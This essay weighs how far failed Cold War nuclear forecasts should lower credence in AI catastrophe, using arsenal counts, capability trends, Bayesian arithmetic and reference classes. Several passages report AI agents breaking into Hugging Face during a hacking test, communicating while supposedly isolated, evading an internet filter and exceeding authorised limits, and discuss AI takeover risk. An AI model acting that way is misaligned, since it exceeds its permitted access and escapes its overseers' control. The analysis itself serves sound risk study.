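The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the NNSA, the agency that maintains it. The world total kept rising for almost twenty more years because the Soviet Union was still building. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count, puts the world peak at about 70,300 in 1986. By its estimate, 12,187 warheads remained at the beginning of 2026, of which 9,745 were available to the armed forces and the rest were awaiting dismantlement. All the world totals are estimates because governments keep most of these numbers secret.

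The world's usable nuclear warheads have a combined yield of more than 135,000 Hiroshima bombs, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). That is roughly 2,000 megatons, a tenth of what the United States alone had in 1960. But after a long decline, the number of usable warheads has risen every year since 2017, by about 5 per cent in all.

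These figures measure how much damage a war could do, not how likely one was in a given year. The most dangerous crisis came in 1962, when there were far fewer warheads than in 1986. The number of weapons on alert is also a poor guide to the likelihood of war. Norris and Cochran estimate that about 7,250 American strategic weapons were on alert at the end of 1989, over 2,100 more than in 1981, although the Berlin Wall had just opened and war had rarely seemed less likely.

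### Did the forecasters fail because the growth stopped?

Russell made his first forecast in 1950, just before American nuclear yield began its fastest growth, and Snow made his in 1960, when it peaked. Anyone who expected that growth to continue would have expected a much more dangerous world than the one that followed. The end of that growth might seem to explain why the forecasts failed.

That explanation fits Russell's prediction better than Snow's. Nuclear arsenals shrank during the fourteen years before Russell's deadline, but grew rapidly for most of the ten years Snow's prediction covered. Snow's mistake was about how many states would have nuclear weapons.

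The Harvard and MIT experts who met in 1974 thought nuclear war likely by 1999, but they cannot simply have been extending a rising trend. By 1974, the total yield of the American stockpile had fallen by more than half from its peak, and the stockpile held fewer weapons than it had in 1967.

### How fast AI capability is rising

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can finish. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI system. It then works out the system's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the system succeeds half the time.

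GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours in February 2026. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about two hundredfold, doubling about every four and a half months.

These numbers have serious limits. A system with a twelve-hour horizon fails half of twelve-hour tasks, so an employer couldn't leave it to work unsupervised for a day. In March 2026 METR corrected its method and lowered its estimates for recent systems by up to 20 per cent. Its tasks are also becoming too short to show how capable the strongest systems are. In May it gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that it couldn't reliably measure anything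 above 16 hours with those tasks.

Epoch AI, another research group, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the top score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. Between GPT-5 and Astra, it rose by about 16 points a year.

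AI has improved at a fairly steady rate since 2024 on Epoch's index, while the time horizon METR measures has repeatedly doubled. Both can be right because a point on the index isn't a fixed quantity of anything. This means we can't tell from either chart how fast the danger is growing. The measurements are consistent with a hazard that doubles whenever METR's horizon does, one that rises a little with each point on the index, or one that stays near zero until systems pass some threshold.

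AI progress could also stop. American megatonnage fell in 1961, although nothing in its trend up to 1960 suggested that it would. That growth ended once smaller and more flexible bombs suited the military better, whereas AI companies have no similar reason to prefer weaker systems. They can nearly always sell a more capable system, unless it costs too much to run or they consider it unsafe to release.

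### Why safe years say little when the hazard rises

Suppose, for illustration only, that the hazard of an AI catastrophe is 0.01 per cent in the first year and doubles every year. By the fifth year it is 0.16 per cent. Multiplying the chances of getting through each year, as with nuclear war, gives a total risk of about 0.3 per cent for the first five years. In the next five years the hazard rises from 0.32 to 5.12 per cent, and the total risk is about 9.6 per cent, or 31 times as high.

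A constant hazard of 1.04 per cent a year would give the same risk over the ten years, but spread evenly, with about 5.1 per cent in each half. Each safe year would then be equally strong evidence against that hazard. With the doubling hazard, the first five years supply only about 3 per cent of the evidence that ten safe years would provide, and the tenth year alone supplies half. Here we measure evidence by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between "no hazard" and the hazard in question, because these logarithms add up from year to year.

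The growth might also stop. The next table adds two cases in which the hazard stops doubling after the first five years.

| Course of the hazard | Risk in years 1–5 | Risk in years 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1.04% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Starts at 0.01% and doubles every year | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Doubles until year 5, then stays at 0.16% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Doubles until year 5, then halves every year | 0.3% | 0.15% |

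The last three rows all give the same chance of getting through the first five years safely, so someone who has just done so can't use that record to choose between them. Yet the risk in the next five years is more than sixty times as high in the second row as in the fourth. To choose, they would need evidence about why the hazard was rising and whether the cause will continue.

The nuclear record is more informative than the AI record because it covers the years when the arsenals were largest. The world had more than 37,000 warheads throughout the period from 1965 to 1985. If the hazard rose with the number of weapons, the record includes two decades when it was near its highest level. The AI record includes no such period, because the systems of every past year were weaker than today's.

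Here too, someone who believes in a rising hazard needs to set the numbers beforehand. Otherwise they can seem, like Alexander's doctor with the untested drug, never to have to admit a mistake. With the doubling hazard above, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 38 per cent through the end of year 13 and about 7 per cent through the end of year 14. The doubling has to end by year 15, when the hazard would otherwise pass 100 per cent. If no catastrophe has happened by the end of year 14, a person who held this view should have almost abandoned it.

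The view can therefore be proven wrong, but nearly all the evidence for or against it would come in the few years when the danger would be greatest. A government that waited for safe years to settle the question would face most of the risk while it waited.

### The case that capability is not danger

All of this assumes that the hazard rises with capability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known argument against that assumption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy as electricity did, over decades and under human control.

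Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing new methods from making useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations learning to use them. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rearranged whole buildings around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes do the most harm, as in medicine, because users and regulators there demand proof of safety. METR's horizons and Epoch's index measure only the invention of new methods.

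"AI as Normal Technology" also distinguishes capability from power. However capable a system is, the harm it can do depends on what people connect it to and what they let it decide. The paper predicts that organisations will give a system important responsibilities only after it has proved reliable in smaller ones. Against deliberate misuse, it favours defences outside the AI system. A system that drafts an email can't tell whether the sender is a fraudster or a salesman, for instance, so email filters and secure browsers are better places to catch fraud. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses in their own software before an attacker does.

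Their view could be right even if capability keeps rising. Suppose that AI systems produce 100 failures a year that could lead to a catastrophe, and that safeguards miss one in 100,000 of them. The annual risk of catastrophe is then about 0.1 per cent. If the number of failures doubles, the risk stays the same if safeguards improve to miss only one in 200,000, and halves if they miss only one in 400,000.

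The nuclear record gives this argument some support. If the annual risk of nuclear war had been 0.5 per cent in 1955 and had grown in proportion to the number of warheads, it would have passed 7 per cent by 1965 and kept rising. The chance of avoiding nuclear war from then until 1985 would have been below one in four. So either the risk grew more slowly than the arsenals or it started much lower than 0.5 per cent. The events of 1962 and 1989 make the first explanation more likely, because they show that the risk depended on politics as well as on the number of weapons.

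Slow adoption offers less protection against accidents that happen before anyone has adopted the system. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI's testing gave the agents enough access to do this without any hospital or bank having to adopt them.

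Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the damage was limited, that people found the cause and contained it, and that OpenAI then tightened its controls. New technologies often become safer through accidents that people survive and learn from. Their view is persuasive as long as the first serious failures are small enough to learn from, but much less so if a failure might be too large to correct. We can't tell from one well-contained break-in how large later failures will be.

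### Pauses, withheld releases and an accord

After the Hugging Face attack, AI companies began pausing some of their work. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped one form of training for its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, whose systems had broken into outside organisations during misconfigured tests, halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

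OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September but gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities. Later that month it paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer, while the Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that got around an internet filter on 20 September. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, that model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

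On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

These steps are evidence that companies can show restraint despite competition. OpenAI gave up the early income from a new product while its rivals were releasing theirs. But companies can drop a voluntary commitment when it becomes expensive. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had abandoned a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

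Nuclear arms control is the obvious comparison, whatever part it played in keeping the peace. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range weapons, required the two governments to exchange data on their deployed warheads and launchers. No AI company has to give its rivals comparable data. Outsiders know about the pauses mainly because the companies announced them. The closest equivalent to an inspector is the outside evaluator that Dario Amodei promised in September to place inside Anthropic. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

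But verified limits were weaker than they sound. Kristensen and Norris (2013) point out in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that arms agreements had not required anyone to destroy a warhead and had ignored short-range weapons and those in storage. Washington and Moscow stopped exchanging New START data in 2023, and the treaty has since expired.

Some of the deepest cuts were in weapons that such treaties didn't cover. The United States has reduced its short-range nuclear weapons by more than 90 per cent since September 1991, according to the NNSA. The Department of Energy attributed the retirements of the early 1990s to "unilateral commitments" as well as treaty obligations. So voluntary restraint can achieve a lot. But the United States made those commitments as its main rival was collapsing, while OpenAI and Anthropic are restraining themselves in the middle of a race.

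Nuclear cuts are also harder to undo than a pause in AI development. The United States dismantled 12,088 warheads between 1994 and 2023. It has kept about 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled weapons and could rebuild some of those weapons, but that would take time and work. An AI company can end a pause by restarting its computers, and it keeps everything it has learned.

The most important difference is that a limit on weapons, if governments keep to it, stops the growth of the hazard at some level, as in the third row of the table above, while a pause only postpones that growth. If capability doubles every four months and a company stops all progress for two weeks, it reaches every later level two weeks late. The hazard at each level is the same as it would have been without the pause, unless safeguards have improved in the meantime. OpenAI says it will resume training only when it is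 confident that it has additional safeguards in place, a judgment it will make itself.

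## How far should the failed forecasts lower a credence in AI catastrophe?

The failed forecasts should lower a person's credence a good deal if they worry about AI mainly because experts do, and much less if they have studied AI systems. Simple arithmetic can show how large the difference is, but nobody has measured the inputs, so the probabilities below are illustrative unless sourced.

### Discounting the experts' alarm

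Anna starts with a credence of 2 per cent in AI catastrophe, before hearing any expert's view. She believes there is a 90 per cent chance that experts would raise the alarm if a catastrophe were coming, and a 9 per cent chance that they would if it were not. Out of 1,000 worlds like hers, 20 are heading for a catastrophe, and experts raise the alarm in 18 of those. They also raise it in about 88 of the 980 safe worlds. When Anna hears the alarm, she learns that her world is one of these 106, so her credence should rise to 18 out of 106, or about 17 per cent.

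If *P* is the starting credence, *a* the probability of alarm when a catastrophe is coming, and *f* the probability of alarm when it is not, the new credence is

*Pa* / (*Pa* + (1 − *P*)*f*)

Anna then reads about Russell, Snow and Morgenthau and decides that experts raise false alarms more often than she had thought, so she increases *f* from 0.09 to 0.3. Experts now raise the alarm in 294 of the safe worlds, and her credence falls to 18 out of 312, or about 6 per cent.

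Her credence falls by about two-thirds, but at 6 per cent it is still nearly three times what it was before any expert spoke. Even if she ignored the experts altogether, by setting *f* equal to *a*, it would only return to 2 per cent.

The starting credence matters at least as much as the discount:

| Credence before hearing the alarm | After it, if *f* = 0.09 | If *f* = 0.3 | If *f* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
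| 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 17% | 6% | 2% |
| 20% | 71% | 43% | 20% |

Whether one episode justified moving *f* from 0.09 to 0.3 depends on how much experience lay behind the 0.09. If Anna had in mind ten new technologies that turned out safe, about one of which had alarmed the experts, then nuclear weapons are an eleventh case and a second alarm. Her estimate of *f* should rise only to about 0.17, which leaves her credence in AI catastrophe at nearly 10 per cent. A jump to 0.3 makes sense only if her first estimate rested on about three cases, which it may well have, since there are so few unprecedented technologies to learn from.

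This calculation counts nuclear weapons as an alarm without a catastrophe even if the danger was real and the world escaped by luck. Sceptics therefore don't have to show that the Cold War forecasters misjudged the danger, but their argument does require those forecasters to be similar enough to AI experts for one group's record to be evidence about the other's forecasts.

### When the credence rests on direct evidence

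People learn less from a warning when they can examine the danger themselves. Ben also started at 2 per cent, but he has studied how AI systems behave in tests and how well engineers can correct them. He judges that his findings are eight times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. His odds rise from 2:98 to 16:98, a credence of 14 per cent.

The experts have mostly looked at the same evidence, so their alarm adds little to what Ben knows. If he gives their alarm a likelihood ratio of 1.2, his credence reaches 16.4 per cent. If he then trusts expert alarm less because of the failed Cold War forecasts and cuts the ratio to 1.05, his credence falls to 14.6 per cent, a drop of less than two percentage points compared with Anna's eleven.

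Some physicists on the wartime bomb project raised a similar alarm, that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Project physicists answered it by calculating how fast the burning air would lose heat. Knowing that earlier scares had come to nothing would not have helped anyone who could follow the calculation.

Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for AI, and much of what people call direct evidence about future systems is really argument. The persuasive-argument version of the sceptics' case applies to those arguments but not to observations. If Ben's factor of eight combined a factor of two from tests with a factor of four from an argument he couldn't fault, Russell's example gives him a reason to trust the argument less. Reducing the argument's factor from four to two would lower his credence from 14 to 7.5 per cent, before he considers the experts.

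### One failure or seventy

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating how often something happens from a short record. In this case, we begin by treating every possible rate of true alarms, from 0 to 100 per cent, as equally plausible. Each false alarm makes the high rates less plausible. After *n* false alarms and no true ones, the average of the rates, weighted by how well each fits the record, is

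∫ *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

where *p* is the rate and both integrals run from 0 to 1. An easier way to remember the rule is to add one imaginary true alarm and one imaginary false alarm to the record and then take the proportion.

If the whole nuclear episode counts as one failure, the chance that the next alarm is true is one in three. If each of the seven forecasts scored earlier counts separately, the chance is one in nine. Seventy independent failures would lower it to one in 72, or 1.4 per cent. The same history can therefore support an alarming estimate or a reassuring one, depending on how the failures are counted.

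Failed forecasts of the same event are not independent. If seventy forecasters predict rain for Tuesday and Tuesday stays dry, knowing that one was wrong tells us that all were, so the other sixty-nine failures add no evidence. Cold War forecasters also read one another and reasoned from the same few facts about missiles and rivalry, so a mistake in that reasoning would have misled many of them together.

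The failed forecasts had different deadlines, and peace in the 1960s did not guarantee peace in the 1980s, so eighty years of peace are stronger evidence about nuclear war than one year would be. By Laplace's rule, the chance of a nuclear war in the eighty-first year is 1 in 82. But that figure applies only to nuclear war. For AI, we need to know how often warnings about new technologies come true, and all eighty years concern a single technology.

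Failures can also be partly independent. By a standard formula from survey statistics, *n* observations with a correlation of *r* between each pair provide about as much evidence as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Putting the result into Laplace's rule is only a rough approximation, but it shows how quickly correlation reduces the evidence from seventy failures.

| Correlation between the failures | Independent failures they are worth | Chance that the next alarm is true |
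|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 33% |

People who worry about AI can make the same mistake in the other direction if they treat agreement among AI models as strong evidence of risk. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers a survey question about the risk. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a much narrower range than among human experts. But developers train their models on much of the same writing, so the 241 answers may amount to little more than one summary of what people have already written.

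Anyone using Laplace's rule must also decide what counts as a true alarm. In *Memetic Judo #1*, a contributor, Will Petillo, lists the four scientific doomsday claims he can remember that had wide support among relevant experts: a population crisis, the hole in the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war. He considers the first false and thinks that people averted the other three, wholly or in large part. If an alarm counts as true when the danger was real, Petillo's list has three true alarms out of four, and Laplace's rule gives the next one a 67 per cent chance of being true. That chance falls to 17 per cent if the catastrophe must actually happen, because the list then has no true alarms. Petillo admits that his judgements are subjective, but anyone making a more careful list would have to make the same choice.

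Neither one in three nor 67 per cent is a sensible credence in AI catastrophe. With no record, Laplace's rule gives a probability of one in two, which is far too high a starting point for the end of humanity. With a record this short, that starting point largely determines the result.

Forecasters have run into the same problem in estimating when AI will match human abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a method by Tom Davidson that applies versions of Laplace's rule to the years of failed attempts so far. With his basic assumptions, the central estimate falls around the middle of this century. When he allows for the rapid growth of computing power in AI research, it can fall as early as the 2030s. Both estimates use the same history of failure, but measuring it in computing power gives the later years more weight.

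### Trying other reference classes

We could base the starting rate on past cases that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI, instead of picking one arbitrarily. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected several classes of such cases and estimated what each implies about the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction in its first fifty years. He calls the exercise rough and its results a starting point that people should adjust for what they know about AI.

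| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Weighted average | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that faced a newly capable species | 0 | 6.7% | 67% |
| Inventions that might have seemed to threaten extinction | 0.6% | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Products with serious defects | Almost 0 | 2.3% | 58.5% |
| Recorded AI accidents, extrapolated | 0 | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| Other alleged causes of extinction, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0 | 0.005% | 0.06% |

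The average for displaced species is more than 1,200 times the average for other alleged causes of extinction. If Anna started from the first average, she would reach 42 per cent after accounting for the experts' alarm, or 18 per cent with the Cold War discount. If she started from the second, she would reach 0.05 per cent, or 0.02 per cent with the discount. The discount never changes her answer by more than a factor of about three, so her choice of reference class matters far more than what she concludes about the nuclear forecasters.

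People who agree on a reference class can still draw different probabilities from it. About half of the species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them, which suggests a 50 per cent chance of extinction for a species that meets a cleverer one. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average for a great ape is about 6 per cent. The average across some 450 species of primate is 0.1 per cent. All three figures come from the same fossil evidence and differ only in which animals count as intelligent enough to compare with AI.

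People sometimes argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and that AI could control ours in the same way. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives reasons to be careful with this comparison. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. A more important difference is that chimpanzees had no influence over how humans evolved, whereas people will shape many features of the AI systems they build. This is a good reason to start with a credence below 50 per cent, but it doesn't determine how far below.

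New technology in general seems a more neutral reference class, and it includes nuclear weapons. Freitas-Groff picked out inventions that he could imagine causing extinction or something close to it. He used a variant of Laplace's rule that gives a probability of 1/(2*n* + 2) when none of *n* inventions has caused extinction. When he grouped similar inventions into categories, he got 5 per cent, which implies nine categories. When he counted each invention separately, he got 0.6 per cent, which implies about 81.

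The nuclear case has little effect on the estimate from this class. Leaving out nuclear weapons would raise the estimate from 5 to 5.6 per cent if they are one of the nine categories, and by less than a hundredth of a percentage point if they are one of the 81 inventions. The failed nuclear forecasts can have a large effect only within a very small class, such as technologies that leading experts thought would probably destroy civilisation, but in a class that small the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. Someone who begins with the inventions class has already counted the Cold War once and should not apply the full discount for it again.

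All these figures are for extinction and leave out a permanent loss of human control. Freitas-Groff estimates that superhuman AI would come to control between 5 and 60 per cent of the resources humans now have. People might hand over some of those resources willingly and benefit from it, so this isn't a probability of catastrophe. But it suggests that reference classes chosen for extinction alone will understate the risk.

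People tend to choose a reference class that fits what they already think of AI. Field found two clusters of experts, one that compares AI to other software and one that compares it to a species. A sceptic and a worrier who both start from "the historical record" may therefore only be restating their disagreement. Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side keeps answering the other's examples with its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class a person must accept to get a high or low estimate.

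Someone who can't decide between two reference classes should average the probabilities they imply, and the class with the higher probability will usually dominate. If Ben gives 90 per cent of the weight to other alleged causes of extinction and 10 per cent to displaced species, his average is 0.67 per cent, about 125 times what the first class implies alone. To get an average near 0.005 per cent, he would have to be almost certain that the comparison with species is worthless. But anyone can raise the average by inventing a class that implies an even higher probability, so the weights also need to be justified.

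### Outside views and inside views

Psychologists distinguish between the outside view, which forecasts from how similar cases turned out and ignores the details of the case at hand, and the inside view, which reasons from those details. Most of the argument from failed nuclear forecasts takes the outside view. Critics of the argument have raised opposite objections to that approach.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider extinction by AI so unlike any past event that no reference class is useful for estimating its probability. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk because thousands of similar drivers have had accidents. Wars and political crises are harder to predict, but forecasters can still find rough parallels. Narayanan and Kapoor reject both animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as reference classes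 for AI extinction, because neither helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They add that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind", since every choice of class involves some intuition.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept one estimate of extinction risk, the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them work out how often a large one should happen. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. When Freitas-Groff extrapolated from recorded AI accidents, the chance of eight billion deaths came out higher for a single year than for all the AI companies or patents since 1982. He calls this a fluke of fitting a curve to very few cases, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about such estimates.

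A forecaster's past success can't fill the gap either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. He would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold, yet under one common scoring method it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that he was worse. A record of Cold War predictions is far too short to reveal such an error.

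If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI is too unusual to have a reference class, sceptics can't use failed predictions of nuclear war, or any other precedent, to show that catastrophe is unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor don't do this in their essay. They argue that governments shouldn't rely on any of the probability estimates, and they put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI. But they list only reasons why the estimates may be too high, and they acknowledge in a note that they set aside reasons why the estimates may be too low.

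Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who takes the danger from AI very seriously, makes a different complaint in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021). He noticed that people used “outside view” for methods as different as extending a trend, deferring to a crowd, correcting for someone's bias and rejecting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He estimated that only about a fifth of the uses involved a reference class. Forecasting from a large set of closely similar cases has a good record, and he thinks the other methods get undeserved credibility from sharing its name. He doesn't object to any of them, but he wants people to say which one they are using.

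Kokotajlo's advice is useful here because each version of the sceptics' argument relies on a different method. The alarm-bias version corrects for bias, usually by a guessed amount. The rarity version uses a reference class. Comparing the bomb with AI is what he would call an analogy, since there is only one past case and people dispute how similar it is. An analogy can still be informative, but the success of methods that use thousands of cases doesn't show that it is reliable.

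One reviewer thought Kokotajlo's advice was too absolute, because taking an outside view, broadly defined, had often improved the reviewer's own judgements. Another commenter thought the terms "inside view" and "outside view" still marked a real difference between reasoning from mechanisms and reasoning from patterns. Kokotajlo agreed that the milder advice, to pause and say what one means, was very sensible.

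Carlsmith shows how to take outside-view doubts seriously without giving up an argument. Before multiplying his probabilities together, he lists two doubts. The first is that his picture of power-seeking AI systems is a very specific way for the future to go, and he suspects that visions of this type are generally wrong, often for reasons that nobody discussed. This is close to the lesson that sceptics draw from Russell. The second is that the people he talks to most about AI are his friends and colleagues, most of whom share his concern, which is close to the sceptics' charge of bias.

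He tried to allow for both doubts in his 5 per cent estimate, though he calls the adjustment hazy. Anyone who lowers that figure further because of the failed Cold War forecasts will count part of the same doubt twice. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate above 10 per cent despite these doubts. He also regards an estimate built on his six steps as a lower limit, because AI could take power in some way that skips one of them.

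The success of forecasting from base rates is a better defence for sceptical forecasters than a list of failed predictions. Freitas-Groff cites Tetlock and Dan Gardner's finding that the best forecasters usually begin with a base rate and then adjust it. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with pandemics. Centuries of natural plagues suggest about a 20 per cent chance of a very severe one by 2100, which a forecaster can lower to allow for modern medicine. Someone who only imagined how a plague might spread could arrive at almost any estimate.

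For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 generalist forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger from AI over the next century. It ran the study in April and May 2023 to find out what lay behind the gap in its earlier tournament and to test how far discussion could bring the two sides together. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of the disagreements came from basic differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

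That result fits the difficulty of choosing a reference class. A forecaster who thinks the world usually changes slowly will see AI as one more technology and start with a very low probability of catastrophe. Someone who thinks a few inventions have changed everything will start higher, and both can claim to have used a base rate. Pandemic forecasters can settle such a dispute by looking at centuries of plagues, but AI has no comparable record. Starting from a low base rate is still reasonable for someone who has not examined the evidence about AI. Refusing to adjust it after examining that evidence is less reasonable, since the forecasters whose success is the reason to use this method do adjust their estimates.

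Waiting won't settle the matter soon either. *The Extinction Tournament* notes that humanity's survival to 2100 would hardly show whether 3 per cent or 0.4 per cent was the better estimate of the risk. Survival has a probability of 97 per cent under the first estimate and 99.6 per cent under the second, so it would favour the lower estimate by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03.

### What a lower credence means for precaution

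Suppose Anna accepts the whole discount and moves from 17 to 6 per cent. Whether she should now support fewer precautions depends on what each one costs and how much it would help. If *L* is the loss from a catastrophe, *r* the share of the risk that a precaution removes and *C* its cost, the precaution is worth having when her credence is above

*C* / (*rL*)

If the loss from an AI catastrophe is set at 100, a programme of outside inspections that costs 0.01 and removes a tenth of the risk is worth having at any credence above 0.1 per cent. A long halt to AI development that costs 5 and removes half of the risk is worth having only above 10 per cent. Anna should therefore support both at 17 per cent, but only the inspections at 6 or 2 per cent. Someone who started from the 0.005 per cent for other alleged causes of extinction would support neither.

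The failed forecasts therefore matter most for expensive measures, which a credence of 17 per cent would justify but 6 per cent would not. People disagree just as much about the other numbers in the calculation, such as the cost of a halt. If that cost were 1 instead of 5, the threshold for action would fall to 2 per cent, and Anna would make the same decision with or without the Cold War discount.

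The formula fails if someone treats the loss as infinite, for example by counting every person who might ever live. The threshold is then zero, so any credence above zero would justify any finite cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. They worry that very large finite losses have a similar effect, because a guess of 1 per cent could then justify stopping AI development. They recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

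Cheap inspections would pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test, which asks whether a policy works well even if the risk is low. But a reader of their essay asked why governments shouldn't also check that a policy works well if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. The reader doubted that anyone could be confident of this while holding that nobody can estimate the risk.

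Another reader pointed out that a low credence in AI catastrophe may depend on the expectation that companies and governments will take precautions. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, somebody who felt sure that governments would deflect it could put the chance of extinction near zero, but that would be a terrible reason to cancel the deflection mission. To decide whether a precaution is worth taking, Anna needs to know how likely a catastrophe would be without it. She can't get that number from the nuclear record, even for nuclear war, because governments were trying to prevent one throughout the peace.
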